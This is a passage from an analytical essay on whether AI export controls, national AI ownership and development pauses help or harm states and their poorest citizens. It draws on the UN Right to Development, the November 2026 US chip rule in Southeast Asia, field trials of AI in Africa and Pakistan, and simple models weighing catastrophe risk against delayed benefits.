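Ownership can also help a country apply its own law. A model trained mostly on American text might give a widow in Jakarta confident but wrong advice about her inheritance. She needs correct advice, whoever owns the model, but when Indonesia's parliament changes the inheritance rules, someone has to update it. A country that owns the model can order the update, while one that buys access has to ask the seller for it. A country with a large market can force foreign sellers to comply, but a small one like Barbados probably can't. Citizens share in this control as voters whose laws take effect. If they have no real vote, ownership may serve only their rulers, who could train the national model not to discuss a rigged election.

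Protection from being cut off matters to the patients and farmers who use a service, as the Pakistani example showed. It also lets their government vote as it likes at the UN without worrying that its hospitals will lose their software. Philosophers who value non-domination would object to the exporter's power to cut off the service even if it never used that power. How much citizens gain from their government's independence depends partly on whether its foreign policy serves them.

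A national data centre may protect a country less against being cut off from AI than it seems to. It needs replacement chips and software updates, and if it runs a foreign company's closed model, the company may be able to withdraw the model. A downloaded open model keeps working for as long as the country has machines to run it. A ministry worried mainly about being cut off might do better to keep a copy of an open model on modest hardware than to build a large data centre.

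Some people would still want their nation to build its own AI because they would be proud of it, and even that pride may benefit individuals. The political philosopher Yael Tamir argues that people's self-image depends heavily on their nation's standing, so a Kenyan might feel more respected in a world where Kenyans build AI as well as use it. That benefit is real, though a poor family might reasonably prefer that their government spend the money on a clinic.

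### Minorities and nations without a state

If nations have a claim to their own AI, both the Turks and the Kurds have one. Suppose the Turkish government trained a national model that worked only in Turkish. The model would make Turkey less dependent on foreign companies, but it could make Kurdish speakers more dependent on Turkish. A foreign model that worked well in Kurdish might do more for the Kurds as a nation, and a chip restriction that delayed the Turkish model might not harm them.

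Tamir argues that each nation should have a public sphere in which it is the majority. She thinks a federation or a cross-border association could provide this, so not every nation needs a sovereign state. For AI, this could mean a Kurdish university that runs its own model, or a shared archive of Yoruba speech for people in both Nigeria and Benin. Such projects need far less compute than a frontier model, so limits on frontier training might barely affect them.

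Most states contain more than one nation, which also complicates the restricting country's case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that an argument for favouring one's nation doesn't automatically justify favouring everyone in one's state. For example, an American official wants to protect all Americans, including members of the Navajo Nation and immigrants who became citizens last year. A nationalist can reply that all these people share an American identity alongside their other identities. If they don't, the official may have to rely on the statist argument from shared institutions instead.

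### The 1986 Declaration on the Right to Development

Diplomats from poorer countries often express claims like these as a right to development. The UN General Assembly adopted its Declaration on the Right to Development in December 1986 by 146 votes to 1, with the United States voting against and 8 countries abstaining. The Declaration isn't a treaty and doesn't bind states, but its first two articles address who holds the right.

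Article 1 entitles "every human person and all peoples" to participate in, contribute to and enjoy development. It also includes peoples' right to self-determination and full sovereignty over their natural wealth and resources. That sovereignty gives the Congolese people a claim to the minerals under their land, but not to chips that a Taiwanese factory makes from them.

Under Article 2, the human person is the central subject of development and should actively participate in it and benefit from it. All human beings share responsibility for development, and states have a right and a duty to make national development policies. But those policies must aim to improve the well-being of the entire population and of all individuals, through their free and meaningful participation and a fair distribution of the benefits. A government that wants chips for a surveillance system therefore can't easily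 appeal to this right.

The wording of Article 1 was a compromise. Mussi (2026), in *The Draft International Covenant on the Right to Development*, explains that richer states thought all human rights belonged to individuals, while poorer states saw the right to development as collective. She and several other scholars read the final text as giving the right to both individuals and peoples, which leaves open who counts as a people. A UN expert body on the right to development has declined to give a single definition because the situations in which groups claim the right vary so much.

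Rulings by African human rights bodies show that a people within a state can hold the right to development against its own government. In 2009 the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights ruled against Kenya for displacing the Endorois, an indigenous community, from their ancestral land. It treated the Endorois as a people with their own right to development, and held that a state violates the right if it fails on either the process or the outcome of development. In a 2017 case about another Kenyan community, the Ogiek, the African Court held that "peoples" can include ethnic groups within a state. Both cases applied the African Charter rather than the UN Declaration.

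Chinese diplomats tend to speak of the right to development as though countries held it. At an anniversary meeting in September 2026, China's representative Sun Lei said that all countries have an equal right to pursue development, according to Zhang's *UN calls for renewed efforts to realize right to development* (2026). A representative of Burundi, speaking for the African Group, was concerned with inequalities both within and between countries. Xinhua's *China calls for stronger global cooperation to advance right to development* (2026) reports that Sun went further in October, calling for an end to unilateral sanctions and "long-arm jurisdiction" (the use of one country's law to control conduct in another) and for faster technology transfer to close the AI divide.

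Huang Chao, a researcher at the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences, shows concern for both nations and individuals in *40年后，当“发展”被“安全”边缘化* (2026), a Chinese-language essay on security displacing development. He criticises rich countries' technology barriers and warns that developing countries risk a "new dependence" in technology, data and standards. He also wants governments to remove barriers at home for women, disabled people and minorities. A country could escape dependence on foreign AI without helping these groups.

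### The draft covenant and a refused chip licence

A treaty could turn parts of the Declaration into binding law. Akram (2023) presented a complete text, *Draft international covenant on the right to development*, to the UN Human Rights Council, which sent it to the General Assembly for negotiation. In November 2024, an Assembly committee voted 129 to 25, with 30 abstentions, for a resolution that took note of this step, according to the Third World Network. States had still not adopted a covenant by the September 2026 meeting, where Sun called for work on one to advance. Mussi thinks the work could move faster or face long negotiations.

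Under the draft, individuals and peoples still hold the right. States make development policy "on behalf of the rights holders", so a government acts more like a trustee than an owner. The distinction matters if, for example, the United States refuses to license 20,000 chips for a Kenyan national data centre. The Kenyan government had planned to use the centre to offer health and farming advice to 10 million rural people, and to build it on land where a small indigenous community grazes cattle. An American company then offers the same 10 million people an equally good service at the same price.

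If individuals hold the right to development, the company's offer resolves most of the complaint, because the rural users still get the advice. But Article 1 of the Declaration covers participating in and contributing to development as well as enjoying it. Kenyan engineers who would have built the service lose a chance to contribute, and users may have less say in how it works. These engineers and users still have a complaint, though a weaker one than a sick patient's.

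If the right to development belongs to peoples, Kenyans as a people have lost a choice about how to develop, and the American service doesn't restore that choice. But the herders are also a people, and they may see the refusal as a reprieve because it could protect their home. The draft covenant would require their government to seek the free, prior and informed consent of indigenous peoples before approving a project on their land.

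If the state itself holds the right, as Sun's remarks imply, the refusal wrongs Kenya whatever happens to the rural users or the herders. This reading makes the complaint easy to state, but neither the Declaration nor the draft covenant supports it well, because both tie the state's right to make policy to the well-being of its population.

Kenya could still use the draft against the refusal. States that joined the covenant would promise not to impair one another's ability to set and carry out their own development priorities, including through trade. They would also have to set up legal frameworks to assess the effects of their laws in advance. The draft separately bans measures that coerce a state into giving up its sovereign rights in violation of international law. Refusing chips because smugglers might divert them to a hostile army probably wouldn't count as such coercion, but demanding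 that Kenya change its UN votes in return for a licence might.

The draft covenant gives exporters little protection for an ordinary security exception. It reaffirms states' existing duties to maintain peace and leaves the UN Charter intact, but it allows limits on the right to development only where they result from lawful limits on other human rights. That gives countries with strict export controls a reason not to join. The covenant would take effect after 20 ratifications, so it could enter into force without binding any country that makes advanced chips.

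The draft's proposed committee of experts could still comment when a state's failure to cooperate harmed someone's right to development, even if that state had not joined. Individuals and peoples could request a review, so the Kenyan engineers or the herders might be able to use it, though Mussi doubts they could easily show how another state's failure had affected them. The Kenyan government couldn't request one in its own name, because the draft doesn't make states rights holders.

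## What restrictions do to a state's prospects and to its poor

When a country's economy grows, its poor usually gain too. *Growth Still Is Good for the Poor* (Dollar, Kleineberg and Kraay, 2016) compared average incomes with the incomes of the poorest 40 percent in 121 countries over four decades. On average, both rose at the same rate. So if an AI restriction slowed a country's growth for years, the best first guess would be that its poor lost roughly in proportion.

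That guess is less reliable for AI infrastructure than for most industries. A garment factory pays wages to thousands of people with little schooling, while a data centre is mostly imported machinery that a few hundred people can run. Losing the data centre could hurt a country's growth figures more than it hurts its poor.

A restriction can harm poor people by shrinking the local AI industry and the taxes it pays, or by cutting off AI services that they or their clinics use. It can also affect jobs in call centres and other businesses that sell services abroad, and it can leave a government dependent on foreign suppliers who may later raise prices or ask for favours. These effects can occur separately. For example, a chip rule could bankrupt a cloud company in Bandung without affecting the AI adviser on a rice farmer's phone.

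### The US rule of November 19, 2026

The US Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, affects who may own advanced chips in Southeast Asia and Brazil much more than who may use AI there.

One is the licence requirement for chips going to data centres that rent large amounts of compute to companies from Macau or countries under a US arms embargo, including China. According to Morrison Foerster, the control applies above 12 million units of processing performance, at one site or across linked sites. That is only about 760 Nvidia H100 chips, by the conversion TrendForce used for the old Diffusion Rule. The control exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social networks use to choose what to show people.

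The other is the licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. It exempts buyers with a US headquarters or ultimate parent company if the exporter meets reporting requirements. A Malaysian ministry, an Indonesian bank and a Japanese carmaker's Thai subsidiary would all need a licence, but Google would not.

The rule closes a gap in the older controls. Since 2009, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had held that renting out computing capacity over the internet was not an export, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule aims to stop companies from using such rentals to get around the existing restrictions.

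BIS also warned that it would consider penalties for countries that tolerate evasion, including restrictions on imports from them. Import restrictions could affect the poor more than the licences do. If the United States restricted imports from Thailand because of chip smuggling, Thai factory workers with no connection to AI chips could lose their jobs.

### Malaysia's data-centre boom

Earlier American restrictions helped create the data-centre boom that this one threatens. Mustaffa (2026) reports in *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* that Chinese companies turned to Southeast Asia for rented compute after the United States barred them from importing advanced chips in 2022. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion in data-centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). In the first nine months of 2026, data centres and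 cloud computing made up 35.2% of the investment Malaysia approved, or about $30 billion.

The early signs for the industry are poor, but they don't yet measure the rule's effect. Teoh (2026) reported in *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* that, according to bankers, about half of the financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres had stalled. That was on November 13, before BIS published the rule, so the lenders were reacting to a smuggling investigation and the prospect of new controls. A former manager of a Malaysian data-centre project told Mustaffa that up to half of the capacity already under contract in Southeast Asia "may not happen". But the manager also said that operators sign up for large amounts of electricity early to lock in the price. Some of the contracted capacity might therefore never have been built, even without new controls.

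Exposure also varies between companies. A property consultant in Johor, where most of the boom is taking place, said that investors had become more selective but had not pulled out. Projects that depend on Chinese customers face the most trouble, while data centres that host shopping and social media applications may avoid it.

Nvidia may have gone further than the rule requires. The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that the company told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. It was unclear whether the halt was temporary. A seller that fears penalties can cut off buyers who would have qualified for a licence, so counting refused licences would understate the rule's effect on a country.

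Approved investment overstates what Malaysians stand to lose. Suppose a planned $1 billion data centre is cancelled, and $700 million of that would have gone to imported servers and cooling equipment. Approved investment falls by $1 billion, but Malaysian builders and suppliers lose at most $300 million. Suppose the centre would also have employed 200 people and paid $10 million a year in tax. Poor Malaysians would lose some construction jobs and whatever part of the tax revenue the government would have spent on them.

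Poor households might also benefit from restrictions. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said in November that the country's 117 data centres have a combined maximum power demand of about 23,500 megawatts, roughly the output of 23 large nuclear reactors. If many of them are never built, the grid will have more spare power, and other customers may pay less for new power stations and lines. But Malaysia regulates electricity prices, so the government could protect poor households whether or not the data centres are built.

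### Keeping the service and losing the compute

Indonesia's communications minister, Meutya Hafid, has tried to reassure the public that most AI services they use, such as recommender systems, fall outside the US export controls on AI chips, though she accepts that companies building AI infrastructure face short-term uncertainty (Antara News, *Indonesia prepares 3 measures to address US AI chip export controls*, 2026).

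She is probably right about the services, because many of them run in data centres outside the five countries or belong to American companies, which are exempt. The recommender exemption isn't a good reason to think so, because it applies to the control on data centres with Chinese customers, not to the licence requirement for the five countries. An Indonesian online shop that wanted its own advanced chips to run a recommender system would apparently still need a licence.

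Residents could keep their AI while local companies lose control of compute. Suppose a hospital chain in Surabaya pays an Indonesian cloud company to run software that reads X-rays. The cloud company needs 500 more chips and waits eight months for a licence. An American competitor in Jakarta gets its chips in eight weeks and offers the hospitals the same software at the same price. The hospitals switch to the American company, and their patients notice no difference.

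Suppose the same thing happens across the country. Indonesian hospitals spend $100 million a year on AI services, and the amount going to local companies falls from $40 million to $10 million. If those companies made a 20% profit and paid Indonesia's 22% corporate tax, the treasury would lose about $1.3 million a year, or less than half a cent per Indonesian. The loss would be smaller if the American companies paid some tax in Indonesia.

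Dependence on American companies could cost the poor more than the lost tax does. If those companies faced less competition and raised their prices by 10%, hospitals buying the same services would pay about $9 million more a year, nearly seven times the lost tax. Poor patients would bear part of this through higher fees or reduced services. But this is a risk rather than an immediate effect, and prices might stay low if several American companies competed for Indonesian hospitals.

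A government's loss of control is easier to see. The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) reports that Johari asked Washington which companies were importing Nvidia's chips into Malaysia, because Malaysian officials lack proper records of the customers. The United States expects Malaysia to help enforce the controls and may punish it for tolerating evasion, yet Malaysia has to ask the Americans who owns the chips on its own territory. Malaysia could fix part of this itself by keeping better import records.

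Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, told parliament on December 1 that the country would accept American conditions on American companies. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) quotes him as saying "we have no other choice" if Malaysia wants to advance its semiconductor and electronics industries. As he described it, chips that American companies make in Malaysia could go only to the United States. BIS's summary of the new rule doesn't include this condition and mainly covers chips going into countries such as Malaysia, so he may have been describing a separate demand in the trade talks.

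Leaders sometimes claim to have no choice about deals they want. Still, the remark fits what Miller meant by nations whose choices are almost completely constrained. But Malaysia does not meet his test, because Anwar also refused to extend the conditions to Chinese and other foreign companies, so the country evidently still has some bargaining power.

Other governments are cooperating too. Singapore responded to the rule by calling itself a "trusted international business hub" and saying it does not condone companies that use their links with Singapore to evade other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*). More controls may follow, since American lawmakers want to add several export-control measures to the annual defence bill (Wen, 2026, *US chip curbs put South-east Asia's data centre ambitions to the test*).

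In early December, the rule was barely two weeks old, and nobody had measured its effects on prices, jobs or access to AI in the five countries. BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027. Companies have good reason to report their lost orders, but poor patients are unlikely to know that the rule exists.

### What trials of AI found among users in poorer countries

If a restriction did cut off AI services, the loss to the poor would depend on how much those services help them. A few trials in Africa and South Asia have tested this directly, with mixed results.

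*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke, Delecourt and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with 640 small-business owners in Kenya. One group could ask an AI mentor for business advice over WhatsApp, using OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4. The others received a standard business guide. The trial found no clear average effect on revenue and profit. Owners whose businesses were doing well at the start did about 15% better with the mentor, while those whose businesses were doing badly did about 8% worse.

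At these percentages, a hypothetical shopkeeper who makes $300 a month would earn $45 more, and one who makes $100 would earn $8 less. Their combined profit would rise by $37, but the poorer shopkeeper would be worse off. The two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, so the difference seems to come from which advice they chose and how they carried it out. Losing this mentor would have hurt the stronger businesses and might have helped the weaker ones. However, the estimates for the two groups are less certain than a trial's main result, and even the weaker group owned businesses and phones, which many of the poorest Kenyans do not.

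A World Bank trial in Nigeria had better results. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti, Barron Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025) studied a six-week after-school programme in Edo State in which secondary-school students practised English with Microsoft Copilot while teachers guided them. The researchers offered places at random among students who had shown interest. Students with a place scored 0.23 standard deviations higher in English than the rest, enough to move a student from the 50th to about the 59th percentile. On a combined test of English, digital skills and knowledge of AI, the gain was 0.31 standard deviations.

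Students at every starting level benefited, but girls and students who already had higher marks gained the most. The comparison group got no extra lessons, so some of the improvement may have come from the teachers and the extra hours of English rather than from the AI. Teenagers who had left school couldn't take part.

The largest of these studies took place at Penda Health, a chain of low-cost clinics in the Nairobi area. OpenAI and Penda gave some clinicians a tool that checked their notes during a visit and warned them of possible mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) compared visits with and without the tool, 39,849 in all, at 15 clinics. Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. A 16% reduction would, for example, lower the number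 of visits with a diagnostic error from 25 in every 100 to 21.

Patients in the AI group did not clearly recover better, though. At follow-up, 3.8% of them said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most primary-care patients get better anyway, so a tool could prevent serious harm in a few cases without changing this figure much. The direct beneficiaries were people who could reach a Penda clinic and pay for the visit, and the sample did not include villagers in northern Kenya.

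In Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues (2026) taught doctors to use GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, and then gave them written cases to diagnose. Doctors with the model scored about 71% for their reasoning, while those with ordinary reference sources scored about 43%. Because the trial used only written cases, it can't show whether any patients in Pakistan benefited.

All four trials used American companies' models over the internet, so none needed advanced chips in the country where it took place. The patients at Penda would lose little from a rule that kept chips out of Kenya but let Kenyans keep using hosted models. They could lose a great deal from a rule that denied Kenyans access to the models, even if Kenya had its own large data centre.

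The models in these trials are also well behind the frontier now. A restriction on only the newest models would leave this kind of tutoring and error-checking available, though the trials don't measure how much more a better model would help.

### Jobs in call centres

Service exports bring money into poorer countries, and the wages usually go to people who are not among the poorest. AI may now be reducing this work. The workforce data company Revelio Labs estimates in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026) that call centre employment worldwide is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots, so AI is a plausible but unproven cause. In the middle-income countries Revelio studied, half of the workers who leave call centres find other jobs in customer service, sales or offices, usually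 for less pay.

The Philippines has not followed the global trend so far. The national industry association says contact centres and business-service companies there added about 60,000 workers in 2025 (The Straits Times, *AI was supposed to kill this industry*, 2026). The association has an interest in sounding confident, and its figure covers more than call centres. Companies may also still be moving work there from richer countries, even as they need fewer agents overall.

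The effect of an AI restriction on call-centre jobs depends on which countries it covers. If the Philippines alone lost access to good models, its call centres would become slower and more expensive than competitors in India, and clients might leave. But if every country slowed frontier development, chatbots would take longer to replace human agents, and Filipino workers might keep their jobs for a few more years.

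Suppose a call-centre agent in Cebu earns $500 a month, sends $100 to her parents in a poor village and pays a neighbour $60 to look after her son. If a chatbot takes her job, her parents and the neighbour lose money too. A study that counted only call-centre workers would miss these losses. But a foreign customer might get a quicker answer from the chatbot, and a cosmopolitan would have to count that customer too.

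### Forecasts of a wider gap between countries

Economists at the International Monetary Fund expect AI to widen the income gap between countries, with or without new restrictions. In *The Global Impact of AI*, Cerutti, Garcia Pascual, Kido and colleagues (2025) modelled each country's likely gains, which depended on how much of its economy consists of work that AI affects, how well prepared it is to use AI, and how easily it can get the necessary data and technology. The boost to growth could be more than twice as large in rich economies as in low-income countries.

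Better preparation and access would narrow this gap but probably not close it. On this model, chip restrictions could worsen a poor country's position by reducing its access, but the country would still be behind if every restriction were lifted. A government that blamed the whole gap on export controls would be overstating its case.

A country can also fall behind while its people become better off. Suppose AI raises average income by 4% in a rich country, from $50,000 to $52,000, and by 2% in a poor one, from $1,500 to $1,530. The ratio between the two incomes rises from 33.3 to 34.0. The poor country's finance minister may worry about the wider gap because richer countries can outbid hers for chips and engineers. But the extra $30 may matter much more to a mother choosing between medicine and school fees.

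*The Next Great Divergence*, a December 2025 United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) report on Asia and the Pacific, similarly warns that AI could reverse the long narrowing of inequality between countries if governments do not manage it well. It also describes large possible gains, including about 2 percentage points of extra annual growth in the region. Within countries, the UNDP reports that women's jobs are nearly twice as exposed to automation as men's.

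If these forecasts are right, AI could partly reverse the fall Milanovic measured in the share of global inequality that lies between countries. National averages would then predict individuals' incomes somewhat better. But both forecasts depend on assumptions, and neither measures the effect of a particular AI restriction.

A UN scientific panel warned in July 2026 that AI may worsen global inequality. The News International's *UN issues stark warning as rapid AI growth may worsen global inequality* (2026) reports that the panel recommended local infrastructure such as data centres, and said that countries falling behind should consider large investments in computing and data. The panel also found that AI tools work much worse in most languages than in English, or don't work at all. A new data centre would do little directly for the more than 2 billion people who are offline, according to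 the UN's telecommunications agency.

In *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*, a blog post for the Center for Global Development, Grigorian (2026) is more doubtful about spending public money on AI industries. Many developing countries already have high public debt, and governments often measure the full budget costs of such policies poorly. Grigorian thinks these countries have a better opportunity in adopting AI, which they can encourage by governing better and making it easier for businesses to use it.

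The two recommendations can be combined, since a business can't adopt AI without electricity and an internet connection. But they suggest different answers about how much harm a refused chip licence does. The refusal could set a country back badly if its best prospects lie in building AI, but it matters less if they lie in adoption, and might even save the government from an expensive mistake. Suppose a ministry with $200 million to spend can't buy the chips for a national data centre, so it connects 2,000 rural clinics to the internet instead. The country's poor may then get more use out of AI, even though the country owns less of it.

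The ministry may spend the $200 million on something else, such as a sports stadium. Adoption also leaves the country dependent on foreign suppliers, so a government that follows Grigorian's advice has more reason to worry about restrictions on hosted models.

### Four combinations of gain and loss

An AI restriction can help both a state and its poor, harm both, or help one and harm the other. None of the cases below has been observed in full.

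| State's prospects | Poor people | Case | Observed or hypothetical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | Gain | A worldwide slowdown delays the replacement of Filipino call-centre workers, so the country keeps export income and workers keep supporting poorer relatives | Hypothetical |
| Gain | Lose | American controls on China send data-centre investment to Malaysia, and the extra demand for power raises poor households' bills | Investment observed; higher bills hypothetical |
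| Lose | Gain | Tighter American controls stop Malaysian data centres, and the spare power makes electricity cheaper for poor households | Stalled financing reported before the rule; cheaper electricity hypothetical |
| Lose | Lose | Kenya loses access to hosted American models, so its start-ups fail and low-cost clinics lose a tool that catches errors | Fewer errors observed in a trial; loss of access hypothetical |

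Both Malaysian cases depend on whether data centres raise poor households' electricity bills, which is unknown. If they do, attracting them harms those households and losing them helps. If they don't, neither case holds, and the poor might lose a little from the end of the boom through fewer building jobs and lower tax revenue. Researchers could investigate this by comparing bills and power cuts in Johor with those in similar places that have few data centres.

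Indonesia may fit none of the four. Its cloud companies and government could lose control of compute while its poor notice almost no change for years. A cosmopolitan would consider that a mild harm at most, but a nationalist could still consider it serious.

### Whether a government's gains reach the poor

Even where a restriction or a compensation payment leaves a government richer, officials may keep part of the money. The best evidence comes from foreign aid. *Elite Capture of Foreign Aid* (Andersen, Johannesen and Rijkers, 2022) studied 22 countries that depend heavily on aid, comparing when the World Bank paid them with how much money their people and companies held in foreign banks each quarter.

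In quarters when a country received aid worth 1% of its yearly output, its deposits in havens known for bank secrecy rose by about 3.4%, while those in other financial centres did not. An economic upturn, or ordinary businesses moving money abroad, would probably have increased both. Wars, natural disasters and financial crises didn't explain the pattern either. The increase implied that about 7.5% of the aid leaked into the havens, and the rate tended to be higher where aid was larger relative to the economy.

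The figures don't show who owned the accounts. Politicians and officials are the obvious suspects, but contractors on aid projects could have moved some of the money. The figures also don't show that the other 92.5% reached the poor. Stolen aid that an official spends on a villa in the capital wouldn't appear in the offshore deposits, and a government can lawfully spend money on things that mainly help the rich.

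The finding is a reason for an AI compensation fund to be cautious, but not to bypass every government. If the fund paid a very aid-dependent country $100 million and the same rate applied, about $7.5 million would end up offshore. Paying people directly by phone might avoid much of this loss, but it would miss people without phones and couldn't build a clinic. The estimate is also a poor guide to Malaysia or Brazil, which depend far less on aid and would receive most of their gains from AI as private investment and tax revenue.

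The fund could also provide services, such as access to a diagnostic model. Officials couldn't divert this access into private bank accounts as they can with money, but they could still give it first to the army hospital and the private clinics that their own families use. The fund would therefore have to check which patients the service reached.

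## Safety gained and benefits delayed for people who are poor now

A country can survive a two-year wait for a better AI model, but some of its citizens will die before it arrives. Suppose an agreement to pause frontier development delays a model that would have helped Nigerian doctors treat sepsis. Nigeria loses two years of better health care and may make up the lost growth later, but a patient in Kano who dies of sepsis during the pause won't benefit from that growth.

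A catastrophe that killed everyone would destroy a state such as Nigeria as well as kill its poor and ill citizens. A restriction that really lowers that risk should therefore look better from the standpoint of a state, which loses little by waiting, than from that of someone who is poor and ill and may die before the benefits arrive. Governments that object to such restrictions, however, mostly fear that the delay will leave their country behind permanently.

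### How much safety a delay must buy

Let h be a person's yearly chance of dying from something the delayed AI would have prevented, T the length of the delay in years, and D the amount by which the delay lowers the chance of a fatal catastrophe. If survivors later get the same benefits, the delay raises the person's chance of survival when D is greater than about h × T.

With h at 0.5%, a wait of 90 days, the upper end of Amodei's proposal, must lower the risk of catastrophe by about 0.12 percentage points. A two-year pause must lower it by 1 point. These inputs are illustrative, and h varies a lot between people:

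| Yearly chance of dying from something the AI would prevent | Fall in risk needed for a 90-day wait | Fall in risk needed for a two-year pause |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% (perhaps a healthy 20-year-old) | 0.01 points | 0.1 points |
| 0.5% | 0.12 points | 1 point |
| 5% (perhaps a patient with serious heart disease) | 1.2 points | 10 points |

The exact condition is D > (1 − P)(e^(hT) − 1), where P is the chance of catastrophe without the delay. If P is 20%, the two-year pause needs to lower that chance by only 0.8 percentage points, because some of the people who die during the pause would have died in the catastrophe anyway.

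For the average person, 0.5% is probably too high. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), which argues for moving fast, puts deaths at about 170,000 a day. That is about 0.75% of the world's population a year, so the delayed AI would have to prevent two in three deaths for 0.5% to be right. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) attributes to science about 56% of the rise in world life expectancy, which had been 0.338 years per year. On those figures, a year's delay to all of science would shorten the average life by only about 0.19 years, or 0.26%.

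An estimated 4.9 million children died before their fifth birthday in 2024, according to UNICEF's *Progress in reducing child deaths slows* (2026). The burden is heaviest in sub-Saharan Africa and Southern Asia (UN IGME, *Levels and trends in child mortality*, 2026). If a delayed model would have prevented one in a hundred of these deaths, a 90-day wait would mean about 12,000 more child deaths and a two-year pause about 98,000.

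A two-year pause would make up for that in expected deaths if it lowered the risk of human extinction by about 0.0012 points, because extinction would kill more than 8 billion people. Adding up deaths therefore favours the pause even if it reduces the risk only slightly. But a cosmopolitan who wants rules to be justifiable to each person must also consider a child whose own h is 5%, for whom the pause may be a bad bet.

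Proven, low-cost methods could save most of these children, so the lack of a frontier model is rarely the main obstacle. Governments that impose a pause could also pay for vaccines and basic care, which might save more children than would die because of the delay.

### Benefits that reach the poor late or never

A poor person loses less from a delay if the AI might never have reached them. If a woman in rural Chad has a one-in-five chance of getting the new medical tool, her h falls from 0.5% to 0.1%, and a two-year pause needs to lower the risk by only 0.2 percentage points to be worthwhile for her. If she has no chance of getting it, any reduction is enough.

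How much a pause in AI development delays benefits for poor people depends on why those benefits arrive late. If new tools always reach Chad five years after they reach Boston, a two-year pause delays them by two years in Chad too. But if a Chadian village must wait ten years for electricity, the same pause may not delay the tools there at all.

A pause therefore tends to look best for the people whom AI companies and governments serve worst, which reflects badly on how benefits are shared. So a government can't cite its poorest citizens as victims of a pause unless it has some plan for getting AI to them. Experience with simpler remedies isn't encouraging. WHO's *Progress in reducing child deaths slows* (2026) reports that the fall in child mortality has slowed by more than 60% since 2015.

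### Losses other than death

Delaying AI could also deprive people of income, schooling or relief from pain. Suppose AI would make each year of a Kenyan farmer's life 5% better, and she has 40 years left. With a two-year pause, she would lose the equivalent of a tenth of a year, or 0.25% of her remaining life. The pause would then have to lower the risk by about 1.25 percentage points instead of 1.

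A lasting loss matters much more than its yearly size suggests. If the pause left Kenya permanently behind and made every remaining year of her life 1% worse, she would lose the equivalent of 1% of her remaining life. The pause would then have to reduce the risk by another percentage point to leave her no worse off, which is as much as the deaths during a two-year pause would add. A government's concern about national position can therefore also be a concern about its poor, if that position affects how they live. If the pause held back only the leaders and gave Kenya time to catch up, it might leave her better off even before counting the added safety.

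*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that a moratorium on superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds humans at almost every economically relevant mental task) can serve a state's self-interest when the harm from losing control of the AI exceeds the expected benefits of geopolitical supremacy. Kenya has no realistic prospect of supremacy, so on this test it has more reason than the United States or China to want a moratorium. But the test leaves out the possibility that Kenya could lose a place in the AI industry.

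### Delays that don't make AI safer

Some delays don't lower the risk, and a few raise it. The economist Li Gan models this in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), which covers the 18 months between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that beats top experts at virtually all mental tasks. One kind of danger grows with each month that a powerful model is in use, and another comes with each step to a stronger model. A pause stops the steps, but the first danger keeps growing because the existing model stays in use.

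Gan takes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, a one-year pause at the start, with the freed computing power moved to safety research, cuts the chance to 15%. If safety research achieves nothing, the results are very different:

- Limiting capability research so that the 18 months stretch to 30 raises the risk by about 5 points.
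- A one-year pause that begins in month 15 raises it by about 8 points, because a dangerous model is already in use.
- A one-year pause at the very start still lowers it by about 5 points, because developers have more compute afterwards and pass through the dangerous later stages faster.

The 75% figure is a judgement, and surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites have medians of 5 to 10%. If h is 0.5%, a one-year pause must lower the risk by half a percentage point to break even. If the total risk is 5%, the pause must remove a tenth of it, which seems achievable if safety research works at all. If the total risk is only 0.5%, the pause must remove all of it.

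Rivals limit how long one country can usefully wait. In the baseline scenario of *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a leader that pauses alone has about 12 months before its follower overtakes it. If the new leader is no more careful, the patient in Kano has waited without becoming any safer. When both sides pause and comply, the risk is 6.7% with a 24-month pause and 2.3% with a 36-month one. The third year therefore lowers the risk by 4.4 percentage points, far more than the half point needed to justify a year's wait when h is 0.5%.

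A pause can also take away AI that people already use. Under one of Gan's policies, developers put all their spare compute into safety research, and customers get no service for 30 months. Low-cost clinics in Nairobi would lose their existing tools as well as future ones. Other pauses in the model don't reduce customers' share of compute, so those clinics could keep the tools they have.

### Bostrom's case for moving fast

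Bostrom asks when humanity should launch superintelligence if only the interests of people now alive count. He compares launching it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since all of these people will die without a radical advance in medicine.

His simplest model compares launching now with never launching. People have 40 years left on average. If the launch goes well, medicine lowers everyone's yearly chance of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives them about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which means x must be below 97%. If a successful launch added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

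He then allows for waiting while safety work reduces the risk. The best length of wait is

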